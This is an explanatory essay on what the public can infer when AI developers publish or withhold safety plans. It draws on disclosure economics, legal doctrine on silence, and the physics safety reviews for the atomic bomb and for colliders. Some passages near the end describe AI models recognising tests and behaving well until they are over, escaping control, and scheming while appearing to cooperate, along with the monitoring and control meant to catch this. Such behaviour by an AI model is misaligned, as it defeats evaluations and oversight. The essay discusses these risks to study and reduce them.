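The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the result in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman may conceal any of the data but cannot misstate them, because the customer can ask for a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that, if both sides act sensibly, the customer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same proof.

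Economists call this unraveling. Suppose, for example, that the quality of developers' safety plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own plan's quality and can prove it for free.

1. Listeners first presume that a silent developer is average, at 50. Every developer above 50 therefore gains by publishing.
2. Only developers below 50 are now silent, so listeners lower their presumption to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing.
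3. The presumption falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and by the tenth round it is below 0.1.

In the end, only a developer whose plan is worth 0 has no reason to publish it. The rounds don't have to take place, because anyone who thinks ahead can see where they lead. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose listeners assumed that silent developers' plans were worth some amount above 0 on average. Every developer with a better plan than that would publish, so only worse plans would stay unpublished and the listeners' estimate would be too high.

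The proof needs several assumptions, and most of them hold only partly for frontier AI developers. If they all held, developers with good plans would publish them to avoid being mistaken for developers with bad ones, and listeners could safely assume that the rest had nothing worth showing. The public would then hardly need disclosure laws.

| Assumption | How far it holds for a frontier developer |
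|---|---|
| Publishing is free | Roughly true of basic facts, such as who can stop a release; false of details that would help attackers or rivals |
| Listeners can check what the developer publishes | Partly true of test results, if outsiders get access to the model; false of predictions about systems that nobody has built |
| The developer knows how good its plan is, and listeners know that it knows | Doubtful, since nobody yet knows how to control systems smarter than their supervisors |
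| Listeners notice when something is missing | True of an open refusal; often false of a test that the company never mentioned |
| Everyone agrees which plans are better | False: MIRI and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI's 2022 plan was even the right approach |
| The developer needs the listeners' good opinion | True of investors and large customers; less true of the general public |
| Listeners draw the sceptical conclusion | Doubtful, on the experimental evidence below |

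Milgrom admitted that it was extreme to assume listeners can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He also worked out what happens if the customer can take in only a few of the many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible customer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. The same rule is useful for reading a long safety report. If a company ran forty tests of similar weight and published ten, the reader should assume that the other thirty results were no better than the weakest of the ten, unless the company gives some other reason for its choice.

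### When good developers stay silent

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that silence can survive if disclosure costs something. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, explains that in this model a firm loses a fixed amount of value, *c*, whenever its manager discloses. The manager therefore speaks only when the news is good enough to be worth the loss. As Smith sets out the condition, the lowest quality that a manager will disclose, *T*, satisfies

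*T* − *c* = the average quality of everyone below *T*.

On the scale from 0 to 100, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 5 points of reputation, every developer above 10 publishes, and the silent ones average 5. If it hurts as much as losing 30 points, only those above 60 publish, and the silent ones average 30. At 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and listeners learn nothing from silence.

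What a listener can infer from a refusal therefore depends on how much harm an answer would have done. A company that won't describe the layout of its security systems is avoiding serious harm, and plenty of companies with excellent security would also refuse. Saying who has the authority to halt a release does almost no harm, so a company that won't say is probably hiding an unimpressive answer.

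Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is often criticized for assuming the same cost for every firm. In AI, the best plan might cost the most to publish, because it might contain ideas that help rivals build more powerful systems. Rob Bensinger allowed for this when he wrote up MIRI's 2022 challenge. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news provokes another party into harming the firm. In some equilibria, only firms with middling news disclose it, so firms with the best news and firms with the worst both stay silent. This could happen with a plan that depends on a new training method, but it is very unlikely with a plan for responding to an accident.

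Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell these managers from those with bad news, so managers with bad news can conceal it by saying nothing.

The mathematics is the same if some developers know how good their plans are but cannot speak, for example because of a secrecy order that they may not mention. Suppose this is true of half of all developers, whatever the quality of their plans. The others publish if their quality is above some threshold *T*. The silent developers are then the half who cannot speak, with an average quality of 50, and a further 0.5 × *T*/100 who could speak but are below the threshold, with an average of *T*/2. A developer exactly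 at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so *T* must equal the average quality of all the silent:

*T* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *T*/100 × *T*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *T*/100)

This simplifies to *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, which gives *T* = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Developers who can speak do so only if their quality is above 41.4, and 41.4 is also the average quality of the silent. Here are the results for other shares:

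| Share of developers who cannot speak | Threshold, and average quality of the silent | Share of the silent who could have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 48.7 | 5% |

A few developers with genuine excuses can make many others' silence look better than it should. When only one developer in ten is unable to speak, listeners have to raise their estimate of a silent developer from 0 to 24, even though two thirds of the silent developers are choosing not to speak. Companies with poor plans therefore benefit when the public is unsure who is free to talk. A company under a legal restriction can help by saying so, if the law allows, and by asking the authority that imposed the restriction to confirm it.

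Ignorance is a weaker excuse for silence from a developer than from Dye's managers, because a developer that doesn't know whether its plan works can say so.

Managers in these models care only about how investors rate them today. Smith notes that real managers reveal bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they wait. A developer that has volunteered bad results before deserves a more generous reading when it refuses to answer a question.

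### How much one refusal should change an estimate

Listeners rarely know what developers would lose by answering, or what share of them are unable to speak. They can still roughly judge what a refusal implies by comparing how often developers with good plans refuse to answer with how often those without good plans do.

Suppose 100 out of 200 developers have a good plan, so a listener who knows nothing else gives each developer a 50 percent chance of having one. Of the developers with good plans, 60 publish them and 40 decline. Of the developers without good plans, 5 publish something that looks good and 95 decline. Altogether 135 developers decline, and 40 of them have good plans. A refusal therefore lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that a developer has a good plan from 50 percent to 40/135, or about 30 percent.

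Now suppose secrecy is normal, and only 10 of the 100 developers with good plans publish. Then 185 developers decline, 90 with good plans and 95 without. The chance that a developer who declines has a good plan is about 49 percent, so the listener learns almost nothing from a refusal. If 95 of the developers with good plans published instead, only 5 of the 100 refusals would come from developers with good plans, and a refusal would lower the chance to 5 percent.

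The public can therefore learn from a refusal only to the extent that developers with good plans normally publish them. In December 2022 few AI companies had published an alignment plan, so silence alone was weak evidence for Yudkowsky's guess that Anthropic and DeepMind had none, though he may have had other grounds for it. Now that several leading developers publish safety frameworks, the public would have more reason to worry about a company that published nothing.

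The example also shows why reasonable people can disagree after hearing the same refusal. With the first set of figures, a refusal multiplies the odds of a good plan by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Someone who was 80 percent confident that the company had a good plan should drop to about 63 percent, and someone who was 20 percent confident should drop to about 10 percent. Both have interpreted the refusal correctly, so they should be arguing about why their initial trust in the company differed.

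Publishing loses its value as evidence if developers with bad plans can easily do it too. Suppose half of developers have a good plan, and 60 percent of each half publish something impressive. The chance that a developer has a good plan is then 50 percent whether it publishes or refuses.

What a refusal tells the listener also depends on the question, because even developers with good plans will decline to answer some questions. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on conference calls with investors sometimes refuse to give amounts of money, locations and times. The researchers attribute these refusals to a wish to protect commercial information. If a journalist asks Brackwater exactly how its filter recognises a dangerous request, the company will probably decline to answer, whether it is a good company or a bad one. The journalist would learn more from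 a refusal to say whether anyone outside the company had tested the filter.

### How people actually react

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling in a simple laboratory game where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts, but they did not reveal everything. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that they trusted silence too much. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

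If listeners give silent developers the benefit of the doubt and credit each with a score of 40 on the scale from 0 to 100, every developer below 40 will stay silent, and the silent developers' true scores will average 20. Whatever fixed score listeners choose, they will rate silent developers twice as highly as they deserve on average. Developers with poor plans then have no reason to say anything.

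Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who play many rounds and see the hidden answer after each one can learn what silence usually means. The public gets hardly any such feedback about AI safety plans. A company may refuse to describe its plan for years without anyone outside finding out whether it had one, and they might learn only after a catastrophe.

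*Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, by John, Barasz and Norton, seems to have found the opposite. Its seven experiments studied how people judge somebody who declines to answer personal questions. In one, participants chose between two possible dates. The "revealer" had given the worst possible answer to every question, admitting, for instance, to frequently cheating on tax returns, while the "hider" had left some questions unanswered. According to WUWM (2016), 64 percent chose the revealer, although the hider's missing answers could at worst have been equally bad.

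Participants made the same kind of choice when they acted as employers. They considered two job applicants who had been asked for the worst grade they had ever received in an exam, and preferred the one who admitted to an F over the one who declined to answer. Discover describes a similar preference for an applicant who admitted to using drugs over one who didn't answer the question. In Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John says that participants guessed that the applicant who declined had a significantly higher lowest grade, but they still trusted the one who answered more. They could hardly have guessed lower, since F is the bottom grade, but their preference clearly didn't come from imagining a terrible exam result.

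What participants say in experiments like these has no consequences for them, so the researchers also used money. They gave one player $5 and let that player pass any amount to a partner. They tripled the amount passed, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. Players passed less to partners who had declined to answer questions, and got less back from them. People also fail to foresee this reaction. When John and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to answer, most thought that hiding the information would make the better impression.

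The two sets of experiments measured different things. Receivers in the game by Jin and colleagues estimated a hidden fact, and many were too generous, while participants in the other experiments decided whether to trust a person, and many were harsh. The same person can be generous in one judgment and harsh in the other. Participants in the hiring experiment guessed that the silent applicant's worst grade was higher than the other applicant's, but trusted the silent applicant less.

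The settings also differed. Withholding information was normal and allowed in the game, while the applicants and dates had refused a direct question on a form, where people expect an answer. John says people react this way only when they expect disclosure, and that an interviewer who never asks about drugs won't notice that the applicant didn't mention them. The people judged negatively had also hidden information voluntarily, so an applicant who could not answer might have got more sympathy.

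If people react to AI companies in the same way, they will tend to think too well of a company that quietly leaves a bad test result out of its report, because nobody asked about that test, and to be too hard on one that openly refuses a question for a good reason. This tendency and the earlier finding that listeners often miss a smooth dodge give companies another reason to keep quiet or change the subject.

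Neither team studied AI companies, though, and their findings may not apply well to businesses. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015), which covers the work by John and colleagues and another study from the same school, reports that sharing information online can help individuals but hurt businesses. People may also react less strongly to a press office than to a potential date.

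A careful listener can avoid both mistakes by judging the plan and the company's honesty separately. The listener can estimate how good the plan is likely to be from how often developers with good plans would refuse that question, and can judge the company's honesty by whether it refused openly and gave its real reason. An open refusal can be evidence that the plan is weak and also that the company is honest.

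### What courts infer from silence

Courts face the same problem when a party refuses to answer, and they resolve it differently depending on who is silent and what is at stake.

In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a man on trial for murder chose not to testify about his guilt. The prosecutor pointed this out to the jury, and the judge told jurors they could hold it against him if he failed to explain facts he could reasonably be expected to know. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and the Court held that the state penalizes them for using that right when it invites the jury to treat silence as evidence of guilt. The Court recognized that jurors might draw that conclusion on their own, and it did not hold that silence is never evidence.

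*Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) concerned a prisoner accused of inciting a disturbance. Officials told him he could remain silent at his disciplinary hearing but that they could hold his silence against him. He remained silent, and they punished him with thirty days of segregation. The Supreme Court allowed this, saying that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid inferences against a party in a civil case who refuses to testify in response to evidence against them. It also noted that under the state's rules, silence alone could not justify a finding against the prisoner.

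England and Wales allow courts to draw inferences from silence even in criminal trials. Under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a court may draw "such inferences as appear proper" if defendants rely on a fact that they did not mention when the police questioned them under caution, but only if they could reasonably have been expected to mention it then. The police must warn suspects about this beforehand, and a court cannot convict anyone on the inference alone.

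The English test resembles the calculation with 200 developers because both depend on whether an innocent person, or a developer with a good plan, would normally have spoken. The test also deals with a problem that could arise after an AI accident. If a company refuses to describe its safeguards and describes impressive precautions only after one of its models does serious harm, people will suspect that it invented them afterwards. If the company had published a hash of its plan before the accident, it could at least prove that the plan already existed.

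### A company and a private person

The protection in *Griffin* suits a private person. A defendant faces prison, or in some places death, at the hands of a far more powerful state, and may stay silent for innocent reasons such as fear, confusion or shame. Junior researchers at Brackwater are also in a weak position if a journalist phones them at home. They may have signed a confidentiality agreement or have no authority to speak for the company, and they could lose their jobs. A listener should conclude almost nothing about Brackwater's plan from their silence, and nothing about their character.

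A frontier developer has much less claim to this protection. It chose to build a technology that its own leaders describe as dangerous, it holds most of the evidence, and it has lawyers and weeks to prepare a reply. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation, unlike a person, cannot use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. More importantly, the public is usually deciding whether to trust the company or ask for an inspection, and neither decision would put anyone in prison.

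*Baxter* is therefore the better model for a company, combined with the English question of what the company could reasonably have been expected to say. The public may count a refusal against the company, but should look for other evidence before concluding that it has no plan. More serious consequences for the company should require more of that evidence. A refusal to say whether anyone outside has tested the model may be enough to justify an inspection, but not a fine for having no safeguards.

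Chief executives who speak about their company's products should be treated as speaking for the company, not as private individuals. Sam Altman's view of whether OpenAI's models could kill people is not private in the way his medical history is.

### Questions to ask about a refusal

A listener who wants to tell a principled refusal from an empty one can ask:

1. **Would a developer with a good plan normally answer this?** If its closest competitors have already answered without obvious harm, a refusal counts for more.
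2. **How much would the answer have cost?** A company may have good reason to hide how it detects intruders, but not to hide whether it has an emergency plan at all.
3. **Did it answer the cheap parts?** A company that refuses to describe its safeguards can usually still say how often they fail.
4. **Does the reason fit the gap?** A fear of helping attackers may explain a missing description of a weakness, but not a missing name for the person in charge.
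5. **Is it free to speak?** If the company says that it is not, ask which law or contract prevents it, and whether anyone else can confirm this.
6. **Does it refuse when the news is good?** A company that publishes its best scores on a test and calls its worst ones sensitive is probably protecting its reputation.
7. **Has it volunteered bad news before?** A record of doing so makes it less likely that this refusal is hiding a failure.
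8. **Has someone independent seen the missing part?** That person should be able to criticize the company publicly, and should not depend on it for future work.

The last question can matter most. In the example where a refusal lowered the chance that the plan is good to 30 percent, suppose an independent reviewer reads the plan in private and says publicly that it is good. If the reviewer would say this about 80 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones, the odds that the plan is good rise eightfold, and the chance goes up to about 77 percent. Without publishing any of the plan, the company would have gained more trust than it lost by refusing.

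## Writing an answer that can be tested

An independent reviewer can vouch for a plan only if it contains something to check. A reviewer could test the claim "Outside testers will beat our filter less than once in 1,000 attempts" and might find it false, but "We take safety extremely seriously" gives them nothing to test. Physicists have twice had to say whether their own work would destroy the world, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. They kept their answer about the bomb secret but published the one about colliders, and outsiders found serious mistakes in it.

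### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released could then heat the surrounding air enough to spread the fire around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. They also write that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and that the two agreed they needed more experiments to be sure. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

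Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument a year later in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely, and the losses were still greater. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and they could not rule out some more complicated kind of burning. Häggström compared this caveat with OpenAI's about GPT-4.

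The report stayed classified until 1979, so the people it concerned could not read its argument. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantity, which was central to that argument. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used the accelerator, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the numbers. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the report's argument was right.

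In a 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing a reader could use to work one out. Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

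### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole. Others feared a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Others feared that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could push it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

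Four physicists reviewed these scenarios and published their reasoning. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mostly on established theory, which makes all three disasters very unlikely. They also used an argument from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space:

1. Cosmic rays have been colliding with each other, and with moons and stars, for billions of years. Many of them carry more energy than the particles in any collider.
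2. If such a collision could start a catastrophe, it would already have done so somewhere, and astronomers would see the results.
3. So if nature has carried out *N* comparable collisions without a disaster, and the collider will carry out *n*, the chance that the collider causes one is at most about *n*/*N*.

For the change in empty space, *N* is about 10⁴⁷ and *n* is about 2 × 10¹¹, so the risk over RHIC's planned ten years is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

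The argument is weaker for strangelets, because a cosmic ray that hit the Moon would send any strangelet flying into the rock, where it might break up, but two nuclei that meet head-on in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Dar and two colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, from which Dar and colleagues derived a limit of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. Jaffe and colleagues point out that this limit would not hold if strangelets lasted long enough to destroy the Earth but decayed before they could reach a star.

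CERN, the European physics laboratory, published a similar review before it switched on the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the collisions in about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the figure for the Sun is about a billion programmes. For the roughly 10²² similar stars in the visible universe, it is about 10³¹.

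They also addressed the objection that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. They replied that black holes made in this way would mostly carry an electric charge, so natural ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. Uncharged ones would pass through the Earth but would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser and still exist.

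### How small is small enough?

The physicists had calculated limits on the risk but had hardly discussed what limit would be acceptable. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent noticed that neither statement was true. The chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63 percent at the rate Dar's limit allows.

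Kent then multiplied each limit by the world's population, about six billion at the time. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not show that the machine was safe.

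After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and wrote in their revised paper that they do not try to decide what risk is acceptable. This was a proper scientific correction, but the US government had already allowed RHIC to go ahead, based partly on the original paper. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked for authorization again, and its website still had the uncorrected version in April 2003.

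Kent used British rules on nuclear waste for comparison. They would not allow a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that killed about five people. The same rule would allow a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that killed everyone. If the lives of future generations count too, Kent's rough estimate of the allowable risk falls to 10⁻²².

People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts a new risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of old age. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

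De Rújula was right that these figures are upper limits rather than estimates. If current theory is correct, the true risk from RHIC was zero, as Kent accepts. But a laboratory that offers a limit as proof of safety has to be willing to proceed even if the true risk is that high. Kent advised agreeing on an acceptable limit before anyone knows the result of the calculation, and including experts with no stake in the experiment. CERN did not fully follow the second recommendation in 2008, when four of the five members of its safety group worked in its own theory division.

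### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent had raised a further worry in 2000, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Scientists normally ignore a one-in-a-million chance that they have made a mistake, but when the mistake could end the world, that chance is alarmingly high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula:

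P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, the only risk that a safety report can estimate. P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

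P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Lowering the stated figure tenfold would therefore barely change the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, once spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure an argument is correct.

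A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide mistakes into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity. The model can leave something out, as when American weapon designers neglected a reaction in one form of lithium. Their 1954 hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The calculation can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

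The RHIC argument wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are safe. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to check would be on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They estimated the risk in a way that avoided the problem and still got less than one in a trillion a year. Dar's argument for RHIC also takes about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

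Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and *not* dropping it is equally likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the reasoning to their own method, and find that even if there is a 90 percent chance the method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk still rises to about one in ten million.

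The best protection against a flawed argument is a second one that would hold even if the first failed. CERN had three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would be harmless: they should evaporate at once, any that did not should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and the survival of dense stars rules out danger from the rest. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Arguments are rarely completely independent, though, because one mistaken theory can undermine several of them. Ord and colleagues admired the CERN review but did not think it should settle the question. The LHC has since run for years without harm, which its critics also thought was the most likely outcome.

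### Why AI has no cosmic rays

The physicists' best evidence was that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions at higher energies, an enormous number of times, where any disaster would have been visible. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because nature has never produced an AI system more capable than the next one a company plans to build.

The safety record of existing models is the nearest substitute, but it proves much less. If something has been done *N* times without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the chance of disaster each time is below about 3/*N*. A billion harmless conversations would show, with that confidence, only that the risk is below about 3 in a billion per conversation. If users then held ten billion conversations a year, a risk at that limit would mean an average of about thirty disasters a year. The record also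 covers only existing models, while people worry most about models with new abilities.

An AI model, unlike a proton, may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so even many good results may be weak evidence of what it will do when it has a real opportunity. Developers also have nothing like the energy calculation of 1946. Teller and his colleagues knew what would have to happen for the atmosphere to burn and could compare the energy gains with the losses. Nobody has an equation that shows when an AI system's ability to escape control exceeds its developer's ability to stop it.

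As a result, a safety argument about AI is far more likely to contain a serious flaw than one about colliders, so the second half of the formula matters even more. Developers can still copy the physicists' good habits by publishing their reasoning, assuming the worst where they don't know something, and looking for a second argument in case the first fails.

### A safety case for an imaginary model

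Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants set out such reasoning in a safety case. Suppose Brackwater replaces the filter that failed 6 times in 100 with one that reads whole conversations, so that splitting a request into harmless-looking parts no longer works. It now wants to release the model, and writes this:

| Part | What it does | Brackwater's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Says what is safe, in what use and for how long | In one year of public use, the model will not help anyone kill 1,000 or more people with a virus |
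| Acceptable risk | Says how likely the claim may be to fail | At most 1 in 10,000 over the year |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | Few people will try, the filter will stop nearly all of them, and most of the rest will fail in the laboratory |
| Evidence | Gives facts that others can check | Outside testers made 3,000 attempts to beat the new filter, and none succeeded |
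| Assumptions | Lists what has to be true although nobody has shown it | At most 10 people a year will try; each gets 3 attempts before Brackwater closes the account; at most 1 in 300 of those who beat the filter can make and release a virus |

By the 3/*N* rule, 3,000 failed attempts mean the filter probably lets through no more than 1 attempt in 1,000. The yearly risk is then at most 10 × 3 × 1/1,000 × 1/300, or 1 in 10,000, which just meets Brackwater's limit.

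The weakest step is the assumption that each attacker gets only three attempts, because nothing stops someone from opening another account. An attacker with 100 accounts gets 300 attempts and has up to a 26 percent chance of beating the filter. If all ten attackers did this, the yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 116, or 86 times the limit. The other two assumptions are also guesses, but a determined attacker could make this one false in an afternoon. Brackwater should therefore check the identity of anyone who asks detailed questions about viruses, or let its testers use as many accounts as they like and then redo the calculation. A reader told only that the filter stopped 3,000 attacks could not have suggested either change.

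Suppose Brackwater fixes this. A reader might still think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument has some other serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 risk of an attack if it does. The formula then gives 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109, about eleven times the stated risk. Another 3,000 tests of the filter would hardly reduce that figure. Brackwater needs an argument that does not depend on the filter, such as evidence that the training data excluded the most dangerous virology and that the model never learned it.

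### What safety engineers find missing

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that AI researchers have drafted with sixty years of practice in other industries, and finds that the drafts use the name and the basic idea but leave out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of most AI safety cases, which start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing badly wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made a long series of careful decisions while they designed it, and flight tests are only one part of the case for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model. Brackwater's case does not meet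 this standard because it does not explain why the company trained a model that contained the information needed to make a virus.

They also found drafts that skip the argument. One goes straight from the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Brackwater's 3,000 attempts mean little without an argument that the testers were as skilled and persistent as a real attacker.

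Another weakness is that it is unclear what counts as a danger. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known fault, such as a model that pursues a badly specified goal, becomes dangerous enough to include, and who decides. Standards and regulators help settle such questions in other industries, but AI has few comparable standards. Feakins and colleagues also admit that many of the mathematical methods of safety engineering may not work on large neural networks.

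Some risk always remains, and established practice requires a company to record it and name a "risk owner" who accepts it. British law uses the principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the owner may stop reducing it once the cost of further steps would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help where the possible harm is so great that any risk looks unacceptable. But it works best when a regulator can overrule the owner. If an AI company owns the risk and the public bears it, the company can decide that a safer design would cost too much and call the remaining risk reasonable. An agreed limit of the kind Kent wanted would give the company less room to do that.

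Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt thinks they encourage bad habits of thought and that developers would do better to gather evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case mostly means gathering evidence, and that Greenblatt has described what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Their reply is fair for good safety cases, but a company has a strong reason to write a bad one if it needs a favourable case before it can start selling.

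One solution is to have someone else write the case against release. Kent wanted a devil's advocate for colliders, and Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue team" to assess the risk and a "red team" to try to show that it is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, the "risk case", because bodies such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected it. But the ministry can rely on detailed standards and experienced inspectors to find flaws in a safety case. AI has much less of either, so an opposing case is probably worth the effort.

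### What a plan has to cover

A safety case covers one system in a particular use, but the public also wants to know about models that a company has not built yet. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked companies to publish detailed plans for these future models. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he thought it plausible that an AI system could replace a top researcher by 2027, and called it irresponsible to go on without a clear plan. He wanted companies to publish everything except secrets, so that governments, academics and others could criticize and improve the plans.

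Hobbhahn imagines a company that will follow any plan he gives it but will not accept a delay of more than three months. He argues that, at a minimum, the company must keep thieves from stealing the model's weights and keep the model from copying itself to outside computers. It must also make sure that the first AI system to greatly speed up research doesn't get away with scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If the company fails at either task, Hobbhahn expects a catastrophe by default.

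Hobbhahn's list suggests questions that a published plan should answer:

- **Readable reasoning.** Will the company keep building models that reason in words people can follow, and what will it pay for this? Hobbhahn would accept twice the running cost for ordinary uses and five times for the most dangerous ones.
- **Monitoring.** Which kinds of bad behaviour will it watch for, and how often do the monitors miss them?
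- **Control.** If a model *is* scheming and its reasoning can't be trusted, what stops it from doing harm?
- **Response.** What evidence of scheming would make the company retrain a model, and what would make it throw the model away?
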